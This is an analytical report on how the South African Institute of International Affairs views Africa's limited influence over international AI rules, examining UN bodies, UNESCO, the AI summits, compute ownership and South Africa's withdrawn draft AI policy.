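# The South African Institute of International Affairs on Africa's place in global AI rule-making

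## What is SAIIA, and where are international AI rules made?

The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is an independent think tank in Johannesburg that studies foreign policy, trade and global governance from an African standpoint. Since 2022 it has produced a handful of pieces on the international rules for digital technology, and lately artificial intelligence (AI), and on why African states have so little say in them. Most of these rules are soft law, meaning declarations, recommendations and other agreed international texts that do not legally bind states. Governments negotiate them at the United Nations, at UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023.

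The institute was founded in Cape Town in 1934. According to SAIIA's own history, the idea for it dates back to the Versailles peace conference after the First World War. It later moved to Jan Smuts House, on the campus of the University of the Witwatersrand, where it still has its offices. Its five research programmes cover foreign policy, African governance and diplomacy, climate and natural resources, economic resilience and inclusion, and long-range foresight. Some of its funding is foreign, which is relevant when it publishes on Africa's dependence on outsiders. Several diplomatic missions in South Africa became major donors, and a German political foundation, the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, supported one of its recent digital papers.

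The institute also works close to government. The G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, has a companion group of think tanks called the T20, which sends policy proposals to whichever country holds the G20 presidency. South Africa held it in 2025, and its foreign ministry appointed several think tanks, including SAIIA, to lead the T20 that year.

### What SAIIA's authors have published

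The earliest relevant items are two research papers on digital governance, Occasional Paper 337 (October 2022) and Occasional Paper 358 (August 2024). Also in 2024, Njeri Mwagiru, a senior researcher at the institute, wrote a commentary on the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that UN member states adopted that September.

*Digital Public Infrastructure Futures* (Mzinyati and Cloete, 2025) followed in November 2025 as Policy Insights 171. It is mainly about digital identity, payment and data-exchange systems in the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc of 16 states. Mzinyati and Cloete drew on policy documents, Indian and Brazilian experience, and a session in which stakeholders weighed their hopes for the region against present trends and inherited obstacles. AI comes up only in passing, but a few pages discuss why African states have little influence in global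 digital forums. Two African Union texts are important to Mzinyati and Cloete's case. The African Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, is the Union's common position on digital policy, and they want SADC governments to argue from it abroad. They also want the remaining SADC members to ratify the Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection, within 18 months. The treaty is legally binding on states that ratify it.

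*Reimagining Realpolitik* (Bagwandeen, de Carvalho and Murithi, 2026) examines how African states vote and bargain at the UN, mainly in response to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. SAIIA posted the paper, Policy Insights 172, on 17 April, though its cover is dated March 2026. It grew partly out of a workshop in Pretoria in September 2025, and its funder chose to remain anonymous. The paper does not discuss AI, but this report uses it to show how African diplomats operate at the UN, where much of the negotiation over AI happens.

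On 25 May 2026, SAIIA and the Gates Foundation hosted a webinar called *AI, Employment and Economic Inclusion in Africa*. Mwagiru moderated a panel of an official from South Africa's communications department, a programme coordinator from the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency) and a researcher from the Global Center on AI Governance. The discussion focused on jobs, with international rules as background. The event page cites South Africa's draft national AI policy as an example of the deliberate framework Africa needs, although the minister had withdrawn the draft in April after at least six of its academic references turned out to be fabricated.

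SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), an op-ed and the one piece that addresses AI rule-making directly, opens with that withdrawal. The page names no author, though it carries the institute's usual notice that the views are the author's own. The op-ed was most likely published in August, since it covers events of July 2026 and refers to an upcoming September summit of BRICS, the bloc of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and SAIIA last changed the page on 31 August. A version also ran in the newspaper Business Day.

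The op-ed's argument depends on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and on who owns it. It also relies on the idea of digital sovereignty, a state's ability to govern the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. Among SAIIA's authors, Mzinyati and Cloete describe this as independent control over infrastructure, technologies, data and regulation, while the op-ed's author asks for the more modest "capacity to choose your dependencies rather than have them imposed". A country that rents all its computing from foreign firms but could switch suppliers at any time would not meet the first definition, though it might meet the second.

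SAIIA has published very little on the forums themselves. In July 2026 its website had seven items under its AI tag. Four were publications, on skills, digital rights, surveillance cameras in Johannesburg and the "fourth industrial revolution" in southern Africa. None of the seven titles concerned the UN's advisory body on AI, the UNESCO Recommendation or the AI summits. The tag is not a complete index, since it omits Policy Insights 171 and SAIIA's *Building the Africa Stack*, which treats digital public infrastructure as a question of power. Still, the op-ed has only one sentence on the New Delhi summit, and Mzinyati and Cloete cite the UN's Global Digital Compact only once, on affordable internet access, and merge its name with that of a separate declaration on future generations. SAIIA's authors diagnose African weakness in rule-making in general terms, but evidence about what happened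 in particular meetings has to come from other researchers.

### The forums

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the oldest of the global texts. A group of 24 experts picked by UNESCO's director-general wrote the first draft. Governments then revised it, and the agency's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. It sets out principles such as transparency and human oversight, then applies them to policy areas including data, health, education and gender. States are not legally bound to follow its content, but UNESCO's constitution requires each member to submit any recommendation to its competent authorities within a year and to report on what it has done.

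In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which could only give advice. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. Its proposals included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a global fund to help poorer countries obtain compute and skills.

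Some of that advice went almost directly into the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted the same month as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Governments negotiated the Compact, so it has more political weight than an expert report, but it is not a treaty and no court can enforce it. Most of it concerns internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data. The last of its five objectives is the international governance of AI, and under it governments committed to creating the scientific panel and the dialogue.

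Governments settled the details in a UN General Assembly resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the Assembly appoints on the Secretary-General's recommendation. It must publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The resolution requires that summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe dangers but may not tell governments how to respond. Governments and others discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (Khalid, 2026) reports that governments were still finalising the frameworks for the Dialogue three weeks before the Geneva meeting. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs and produces no rules.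 Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

The AI summits are held outside the UN and have no charter, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. A host government sends the invitations and steers the agenda, and states choose whether to sign the resulting statement. Britain focused the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there, and the summit launched an international scientific report on AI safety. South Korea and Britain ran the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, France, with India as co-chair, broadened the agenda to include jobs, public-interest AI and energy use. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

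The New Delhi summit followed in February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America as a political grouping. Before the summit, Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, saw it as a chance to try out and formalise new kinds of cooperation. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to the SAIIA op-ed. The declaration is voluntary, like its predecessors, and makes wider access to compute an objective.

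These places follow different procedures, which affects how much say African states have. In the General Assembly and UNESCO, each member has one vote, so African states hold more than a quarter of the votes. A summit's host chooses whom to invite, and the people who appoint an expert body decide how many of its members are African.

Other venues compete with all of these. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich states and include no African country, has had its own AI principles since 2019. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the treaty is legally binding only on states that ratify it. The newest venue is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, which began at China's initiative in July 2026. According to the SAIIA op-ed, it has 29 founding states, including South Africa, Brazil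 and Russia. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, describes American, Chinese and UN-led models of governance competing for the allegiance of the "global majority", a term for the peoples and countries outside the rich West that emphasises that they make up most of humanity. In Schoemaker's view, this competition narrows the choices of states with limited capacity. It could also give a small state more bargaining power, but only if the state has the staff to follow several negotiations at once.

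### Why soft law matters to a state that did not write it

Soft law tends to take on other forms, so a government in Lusaka or Dakar has reason to pay attention to these rules even though almost none of them are binding.

In November 2023, for example, the OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in a non-binding text. The European Union then used nearly the same wording in its AI Act of 2024, which is binding law and applies to any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based. A Nairobi firm that sells a German employer software for screening job applicants therefore works under a definition that OECD members agreed among themselves. In this case Kenya is a rule-taker, a state that applies rules others wrote, although it signed no agreement to do so.

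Trade law supplies another route. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. This can give legal force to a standard that was voluntary when its drafters finished it. In 2002 Peru won a case against the European Communities in exactly this way: European rules reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, and a voluntary international food standard allowed Peru's fish to carry the name as well. The same obligation would apply to technical standards for AI inside goods such as medical devices or cars. (It would not reach a chatbot that people use over the internet, because the agreement covers goods and not services.)

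International AI rules also influence national policy less formally, through ministries. A department with two or three people working on AI will not draft a national policy from scratch, and the UNESCO Recommendation is free, respectable and ready to copy. UNESCO also offers governments an assessment, based on the Recommendation, of how prepared they are for AI. Officials who complete it describe their country in categories that somebody else chose, and the gaps it identifies can easily become the government's priorities.

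The sardine case also shows that a weaker state can use such texts for its own ends. Mzinyati and Cloete do this on a small scale when they hold SADC governments to the Compact's promise of affordable access. Bagwandeen and colleagues suggest that appeals to principle work best when they rest on norms many states already share, such as opposition to colonial rule, and that African governments gain less from them where the norms are contested. Their evidence comes from wars, not technology. If the pattern also holds for AI, appeals to fairness should achieve more on a widely accepted point, such as access, than on a contested one, such as who may switch off a foreign customer's computing.

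Powerful states can decline soft law with far less harm to themselves than weaker states can. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris and lost no market, whereas an African exporter cannot sell in Europe without accepting the European definition of AI. The op-ed expresses doubt that better texts would do much to change this. Recent declarations and new bodies have opened space for alternative rules, but the op-ed notes that "none has added a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

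## Why do SAIIA's authors say African states have little influence?

SAIIA's publications give three explanations for Africa's weak position. The first is that those with big markets write the rules. The second is that Africans cannot get into the negotiations, or arrive with their own laws in disorder. The third, made in the op-ed's remark about chips and megawatts, is that whoever owns the computers is in charge. All three could be partly true, but a finance minister would spend money quite differently depending on which one they believed.

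### Market power

The oldest argument is about the market. In *SADC Futures of Digital Geopolitics* (the institute's Occasional Paper 337), Hofmeyr, Wolf and Cloete (2022) start from the premises that market leaders usually set technical standards and that Africa's technology industry is too small to compete for this role. African tech start-ups had raised $1.2 billion, less than 1% of the American figure. Standards make products from different manufacturers work together, but also carry assumptions about how people ought to use those products. It follows that American, Chinese and European approaches will largely shape digital norms in southern Africa.

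Hofmeyr and colleagues describe the American, Chinese and EU approaches as distinct models. In the United States, companies lead and the state steps in after the damage is visible. In China, the state directs the companies, and the EU regulates in the name of individual rights. China gains influence over standards by selling equipment, filing patents and sending many participants to the study groups of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Huawei accounted for half of Africa's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks. Hofmeyr and colleagues are unsure where SADC belongs, and they put question marks beside the region in their diagram of the models. In their table, they list digital sovereignty as its policy but describe its governments as hands-off regulators, the same words they use for the American government.

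The paper came out a month before ChatGPT, and its evidence is mostly about phone networks and data privacy, but the mechanism it describes probably applies to AI too. Lawfare describes how large American cloud companies use their market reach to shape national rules on data and cybersecurity, especially in developing economies that are still writing their regulations. Foreign norms also spread when countries copy them. A 2024 T20 Brasil brief for Brazil's G20 presidency gives the example of a draft Kenyan AI bill that would have made companies buy a costly licence before releasing a model, an idea popular with American lawmakers and large American AI firms. Kenyan start-ups objected that it would stifle them. The brief mentions no outside pressure on Kenya to include the clause, and a market leader's power doesn't explain well why local lawmakers would include a rule they were free to leave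 out.

Hofmeyr and colleagues also think Africa's young, fast-growing population gives the continent bargaining power, because technology companies want these people as customers. Governments could use their purchases of digital infrastructure to win more influence in the ITU and similar bodies, provided suppliers do not sway the officials responsible for buying. But Hofmeyr and colleagues do not treat more power for African states as good in itself, because governments can use "digital sovereignty" to censor and spy on their citizens, and new data rules may only move the profits from foreign elites to local ones.

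### Barriers to taking part

Mzinyati and Cloete argue that African states are at a disadvantage before anyone discusses a text. African delegations have fewer resources than those of richer states, and visa restrictions and travel costs keep independent experts and civil society groups away. African governments therefore have little influence over agendas on AI regulation and cross-border data, and follow positions that others wrote. Mzinyati and Cloete also argue that a government with patchy digital law and many citizens offline has less authority when it speaks abroad.

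This explanation is plausible, but Mzinyati and Cloete offer little evidence for it. Their only source on the obstacles to attendance is a 2025 document by IT for Change, an Indian NGO, about the difficulties civil society groups from the Global South face. They give no delegation sizes or visa refusal rates, and no example of a text that an absent African expert would have changed. The visa problem, as they describe it, affects campaigners and academics more than the diplomats who vote.

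Their main evidence of disorder at home is the Malabo Convention, and here they have a fact wrong. They name Comoros, Mozambique and Zambia as the few SADC states that have signed it. The status list of the African Union (2024), dated 8 July of that year, has five SADC signatories: those three plus Lesotho and South Africa. Signing only signals an intention to join, though. The SADC states that had actually bound themselves were Angola, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia and Zambia, and eight of the 16 members had neither signed nor joined. (Mzinyati and Cloete took their information from an article on digital inclusion and disability.)

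Their larger point still holds after the correction, since 11 of the 16 SADC members had not ratified. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still put the continental total at 16 of 55 states in October 2025. But southern Africa is no worse than the rest of the continent, since five of the 16 SADC members had joined, compared with 11 of the other 39 AU members.

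It is much less clear that the gap in ratifying the Malabo Convention damages SADC's credibility. Chatham House attributes slow ratification partly to the treaty's design, which combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, while African countries have generally passed separate laws on the last two. A state can therefore have decent laws without having ratified. South Africa has not ratified, but it has had a data protection act since 2013 and a cybercrimes act since 2020, and it is a far more prominent voice on AI than Mozambique or Zambia, which have ratified. Mzinyati and Cloete cite no negotiation in which another government held a failure to ratify against an African one.

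### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa's own policymaking is better evidence that weakness at home matters. Cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on 25 March and at a special sitting on 1 April. The department published it on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment. It described the drafting process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based", and said the text built on a 2024 framework and 32 submissions on that framework.

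The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft before the end of the month because at least six of its 67 references were invented. According to the SAIIA op-ed, the department had used generative AI to write the policy and had not checked the results.

The draft showed other signs of haste. Its timetable scheduled the final policy for 2025/26, a financial year that had ended ten days before the draft appeared. Its section explaining machine learning drew on a paper about forecasting electricity consumption and another about predicting share prices in Nepal, which are odd sources for a national policy.

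The draft proposed a national AI commission, an insurance fund for harms, an ombudsperson and an ethics board. The op-ed's author considers much of this sound and regrets that the false references drew attention away from it. Adams (2026), founder of the firm ITLawCo, disagrees in *SA's withdrawn AI policy had a State Capture design flaw*. Adams accepts that the citation scandal was real but thinks the government withdrew the draft for the wrong reason. Adams sees a deeper problem in the draft's design, which could ease "state capture", the South African term for private interests taking control of public institutions. By August the government had put the policy framework under an independent expert panel before drafting again. Prosus (2026), a technology investor with its own interest in the rules, praised this step as choosing "rigour over haste".

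The department had nobody to check the footnotes, and more chips would not have solved that. It already had access to a language model that could produce a policy good enough for Cabinet to approve. Similar failures happen outside Africa. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with invented references. But South Africa had spent its G20 presidency arguing that developing countries should help write the rules for AI, and months later it had no national policy to base that argument on.

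### Ownership

The op-ed's author makes a different argument about power, distinguishing formal from functional sovereignty. A state has formal sovereignty when it can pass data laws and adopt an AI strategy, and functional sovereignty when those laws control what happens in practice. Brazil has a strong data protection law and India requires companies to store some data locally, but both rely on processing power from American platforms.

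*Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same gap. A company may order its staff to keep customer data within a region, but the order has no effect unless data centres there have room and employees use the approved channels. The paper treats infrastructure and daily practice as separate conditions, so owning the infrastructure would not be enough.

The op-ed goes on to argue that owners of compute set its price, decide what may run on it and can cut off customers, as American export controls on advanced chips have shown. In its view, African states own very little compute and will keep applying other people's rules until they own more, because "rule-writing authority accrues only to those who own what the system needs".

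The op-ed's author recognises that building data centres at home does not automatically solve this. Cassava Technologies, an African company, has an "AI factory" that runs on hardware from Nvidia, which is also Cassava's partner and shareholder. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* looked at 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. American law could apply to these projects even though they are abroad.

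The op-ed also cites Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* as finding that most commercial "sovereignty" products only rearrange dependence. The survey's conclusion is less harsh, because it says that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer ways to increase domestic control, though they often change how countries depend on those companies without ending that dependence.

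### How good are the op-ed's figures?

The op-ed gives no named sources for its main numbers. Some hold up better than others.

Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to the op-ed. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) says the continent has 2% of data centres, citing a 2025 article from the Human Rights Research Center. The two figures may not conflict, because the second may count data centres regardless of size. The difference is small in any case, since Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives a world total of 67.7 gigawatts in 2026. One percentage point of that is about 0.7 gigawatts, less than the capacity of one of the largest campuses that companies now plan.

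If Computer Weekly's figures are right, the United States and China cannot host roughly 86% of data centre capacity, as the op-ed claims, because the United States has 43% and the top five countries together have 69%. The op-ed's figure is most likely for AI compute, a much narrower category. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China, or 85% together. The World Bank also gives a figure of 86%, but for the share of the world's top 500 supercomputers that were in high-income countries in June 2025, a group that does not include China.

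The op-ed's other figure for the United States, a three-quarters share of the computing used to train advanced AI, matches an estimate from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. That estimate is for May 2025, more than a year before the op-ed appeared.

The weakest number is the op-ed's claim that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South. It probably comes from the T20 Brasil brief, which used a count of more than 470 sets of AI principles from 2011 to 2023. Latin America and the Caribbean produced 5% of them and Africa 2%. The combined 7% leaves out Asia, which the op-ed explicitly includes in the Global South.

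The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) has a newer and larger count of 734 policy instruments up to 2024. The Global South's share rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, but sub-Saharan Africa had only 15 instruments, or 2%. "Fewer than one in ten" is therefore too low for the Global South and much too high for most of Africa. These figures are counts of documents, so a voluntary company pledge counts as much as the EU's AI Act.

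The op-ed also borrows two terms from researchers at the University of Oxford. "Compute North" means the countries whose AI hardware is suited to developing advanced models, and "Compute South" means those whose hardware is better suited to running existing ones. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which reports the Oxford analysis, counts 33 countries with AI data centres, 24 of them with hardware relevant to training, which leaves nine for Compute South. Most African states would belong to neither group because they have no such data centres, so "Compute South" does not mean the same as "Global South".

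Even with these corrections, Africa is very short of compute. But unless influence depends on owning compute, the shortage doesn't show that African states have little influence.

### Does ownership decide who writes the rules?

The European Union is the obvious problem for the op-ed's argument, because its example suggests that a state or bloc can write influential rules without owning much of what it regulates. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's publicly known major AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. Yet companies worldwide adjust to the EU's AI Act. Hofmeyr and colleagues had already explained in 2022 that American and Chinese firms accept European conditions because European customers are worth so much to them. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect".

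Owning cloud infrastructure is also not enough to give a country influence over AI rules. By the op-ed's own account, Russia has built clouds sealed off from the American providers, but its AI rules have not become a model for other countries.

Even the export controls are weak evidence that owning chips gives a state influence, because the American government does not own the chips it stops companies from selling abroad. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American government can give orders to all five because they are American companies under its jurisdiction. An African government would not gain that jurisdiction by buying a few thousand processors from one of their suppliers.

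A reasonable reply is that the EU can keep a product out of Europe but cannot make an American company deliver one. European governments know this, and Lawfare reports that pressure from them is why Microsoft, Amazon and Google have brought back "sovereign" cloud services. A country that owns compute is safer from a cut-off and probably bargains with more confidence. Ownership therefore helps, and may be close to essential for security of supply, but the op-ed is wrong to use the word "only".

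That word also fits poorly with the op-ed's own definition of sovereignty, which a country that rents everything could meet if it had alternatives. One alternative the op-ed mentions is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Washington cannot switch off weights that Malaysia already has, although it could still restrict the chips they run on. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay similarly describes the aim as "calibrating interdependence" and keeping strategic choices open. Brookings (2026) adds that no country can separate entirely from AI's global supply chains and research. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the Global South's Third Way* (2026) disagrees most with the op-ed, claiming that a state can import its hardware and still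 govern if it controls strategic data, public digital systems and its own regulatory standards. This is too optimistic about what happens when the hardware stops arriving, but it describes the EU's position fairly well.

Africa cannot simply copy the EU, because more than 50 governments make its rules and its economic output is well under a fifth of the EU's, despite having about three times as many people. An AI company that dislikes a regulation in Lesotho can stay out of the country and lose almost no revenue. Companies would have more to lose if one authority could bar them from the whole African market, but none can at present. The African Union's plan for a single digital market by 2030 might eventually change this, but Hofmeyr and colleagues found in 2022 that African governments were keener on making digital policies than on carrying them out.

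The three explanations point to different remedies. If market power is decisive, African governments should buy and regulate together. If the barriers to taking part matter most, they need money for delegations and competent staff in ministries. If ownership matters most, neither remedy would achieve much until Africa has more compute. Adding compute is expensive. The SAIIA op-ed mentions a billion-dollar data centre that Kenya put on hold in May 2026 because running it would have taken a third of the country's generating capacity. A few more officials who can read a draft treaty or check a bibliography would cost very little by comparison. They would be useful under any of the explanations, since joint purchasing and contracts for compute also need people who can negotiate them.

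## How much have African voices counted in the UN processes and the AI summits?

Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 member states, or 28%, but it has had a smaller share of the seats on each of the two UN expert bodies on AI and of the signatures at each of the four summits. The table covers only these seats and signatures, which are easy to tally but don't settle how much African voices counted. A government can attend a meeting and not sign, or sign a text it had no part in writing. It can also get its concerns onto the agenda without getting the text changed or receiving any money.

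| Body or text | Members or signatory states | African | African share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO drafting group, 2020 | 24 | at least 1 | at least 4% |
| UN advisory body, 2023 | 39 | 4 | 10% |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Bletchley Park declaration, 2023 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 7 | 12% |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | 12 | 13% |
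| UN membership, for comparison | 193 | 54 | 28% |

The summit rows count states and leave out organisations such as the European Union.

### Seats

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the bureau, or steering committee, of UNESCO's drafting group, according to the university (2021). Other members were probably African too, because the 24 experts came from all of UNESCO's regions (*Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting*, 2021), and an even split among its six electoral groups would have given sub-Saharan Africa four.

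The African share of the advisory body depends on who counts as African. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists four people with an African post or a stated African nationality: the Egyptian lawyer Mohamed Farahat, the Senegalese lecturer Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, Philip Thigo, who advised Kenya's government, and Ruttkamp-Bloem. Abeba Birhane, then at the Mozilla Foundation, was born in Ethiopia, and the co-chair James Manyika was born in Zimbabwe. Adding them gives six of 39 members, or 15%, though it would be odd to treat Manyika, a Google vice-president, as a voice for African governments.

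Africa comes closest to a proportional share on the scientific panel, where that share would be 11 of the 40 seats. iAfrica reports that more than 2,600 people applied, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight members from African countries. Four hold university posts in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Scientists who work abroad can still have ties to African institutions. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But having eight African members doesn't mean that eight African institutions are connected to the panel.

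African governments also had a vote on these appointments, but only on the Secretary-General's list as a whole. The General Assembly approved all 40 names by 117 votes to 2, the United Nations reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

### Signatures

The most quoted figure on exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 African states, belonged to none of them. All 29 countries in the UN's Western European group belonged to at least one, and seven rich countries belonged to all seven.

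The choice of initiatives makes this look somewhat worse than it is. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, which most countries could not join, and the body left out the UNESCO Recommendation, which African governments adopted along with everyone else. Exclusion from smaller groups still matters, because their wording can end up in the laws of non-members, as the OECD's definition of an AI system did.

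Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories at Bletchley Park, and the same three signed in Seoul. Seven African states, including South Africa, signed in Paris, as did the African Union Commission. For New Delhi, the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes 12 African states: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania.

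That is 22% of African states, compared with 56% of UN members outside Africa (78 of 139). South Africa and Nigeria did not endorse the declaration, which is strange because both had signed in Paris and talk about AI more than most of their neighbours.

CIPESA, a Ugandan organisation that works on internet policy in Africa, sharply criticised the New Delhi summit. Nalwoga, in *India AI Impact Summit*, describes a "stark representation gap". Two African heads of state came, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. African start-ups showed their products, but Nalwoga found few Africans in the high-level sessions and thought the organisers had largely sidelined the continent's civil society groups and academics.

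Nalwoga's figures need correcting, though the corrections don't answer the criticism of the summit. The article gives 11 African endorsers out of 92 countries that attended, but the official list has 12, and 92 is the number of endorsers, including two organisations. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

Nalwoga offers two possible reasons for the low number of signatures: the organisers consulted Africans too little, or the agenda did not match African priorities. The second fits poorly with the text, which is mostly about affordable access to AI, skills and local innovation, all of which African governments regularly ask for. Attendance doesn't explain it well either. Togo sent a minister but did not endorse the declaration, while seven of the 12 African endorsers sent neither a leader nor a minister, according to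 Nalwoga. Paperwork may have been the reason, since the declaration appeared late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, with 88 endorsers according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). However, four more joined afterwards, so a slow foreign ministry could still have signed.

### Who set the agenda?

Africans have done better at getting into the chair than the table suggests, at least at the UN.

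In 2019, before drafting began, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science concluded that the "specific challenges for Africa" deserved separate attention. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) presented that conclusion to the drafting group, which Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired. When governments took over the text in 2021, a Kuwaiti diplomat chaired their meeting and Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was rapporteur, responsible for the official account. Only 102 member states took part, and neither visas nor travel costs can explain the absences, because the sessions were online.

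The Global Digital Compact gave Africans an even better position. Sweden and Zambia jointly led the negotiations, and Germany and Namibia did the same for the wider Pact for the Future. Diplomats in this role write the drafts and decide which compromises to try, but they can keep only what other governments will accept.

The African Union Commission wrote the *African Digital Compact* (2024) partly to prepare African states for the UN negotiations, and attached an appendix of guidance for their negotiators. The compact covers AI in one of its ten pillars and global digital governance in another. In the preface, the Commission's chairperson, Moussa Faki Mahamat, called on African countries to "speak with a unified voice".

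The United Nations University's *Shaping Africa's Digital Future and Positioning the Continent as a Global Player* (2024) records that the Union adopted its compact in July 2024. This was poor timing, because negotiators in New York had been working on drafts of the global compact since April. The African text also relied on technical support from GIZ, the German government's development agency. Germany was hardly an opponent in these talks, but ideally the Union would not need another negotiating party's help to write a common position meant to increase Africa's bargaining power.

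The best example of an African role at the summits is Rwanda, which co-chaired the New Delhi working group on human capital. But the declaration's section on human capital only "takes note" of voluntary principles on retraining workers and a handbook on workforce development.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was a chance to test whether African preparation would make a difference. Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026), a collection of briefings by an African policy research institute, set out questions and evidence in advance so that Africans would not simply react to other people's agendas. Linda Bonyo, of the African organisation Lawyers' Hub, became one of the thematic chairs. Geness (2026), in *UN Dialogue on AI will write rules, Africa cannot be a spectator*, urged the 54 African states to align their positions where they could. (Geness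 directs government affairs in Africa for the software company SAP.)

Geness's headline overstated the Dialogue's role, because the Dialogue does not produce rules. The most detailed African account of the meeting is Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). The organisers had framed the safety session around interoperability, meaning how to make national frameworks compatible. South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Both were objecting to the framing itself, and the session had no text that anyone could amend in response. Orembo considers the meeting a success but thinks it had too little capacity for so many competing agendas, and expects the background work before the 2027 session in New York to matter more.

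### What changed in the texts?

Of these documents, the UNESCO Recommendation shows the clearest African influence. One of its four values is living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked where the content of paragraph 23, under that heading, came from. It came from Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that holds that a person becomes a person through other people. The reply in the official report of the meeting cites three scholars of African thought, Moeketsi Letseka, John Mbiti and Mogobe Ramose.

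This changed the wording of a text that 193 states adopted. Ruttkamp-Bloem or another African drafter may have proposed the change, but UNESCO's report does not name the person. The new wording is a statement of values and places no burden on any government or company. UNESCO records no similar African origin for the more demanding passages, on impact assessments and on when companies should share code.

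The draft preamble mentioned the African Union's working group on AI, but governments moved that reference to an annex of the meeting report. They did the same with references to the OECD, the European Union and the Council of Europe because they wanted to remove long lists, so the change was not a slight to the African Union.

Geingos's report attributes many objections to particular countries, but Morocco is the only African one among them. Morocco and Poland wanted international law to comply with national constitutions and not just with "constitutional practice". African delegations may have said much that no one asked the rapporteur to note, or they may have been content with the draft. Iran, by contrast, appears repeatedly. It lost most of its arguments, including one because it missed a deadline for amendments, but it won a separate paragraph on the UN Charter. Pressure from Iran and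 other states also put the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development into the preamble.

Iran is not an AI power and had few allies in the meeting, but its delegation read the draft closely and kept proposing amendments. This counts against the SAIIA op-ed's claim that only owners of compute get to write the rules, at least where the rules are soft law.

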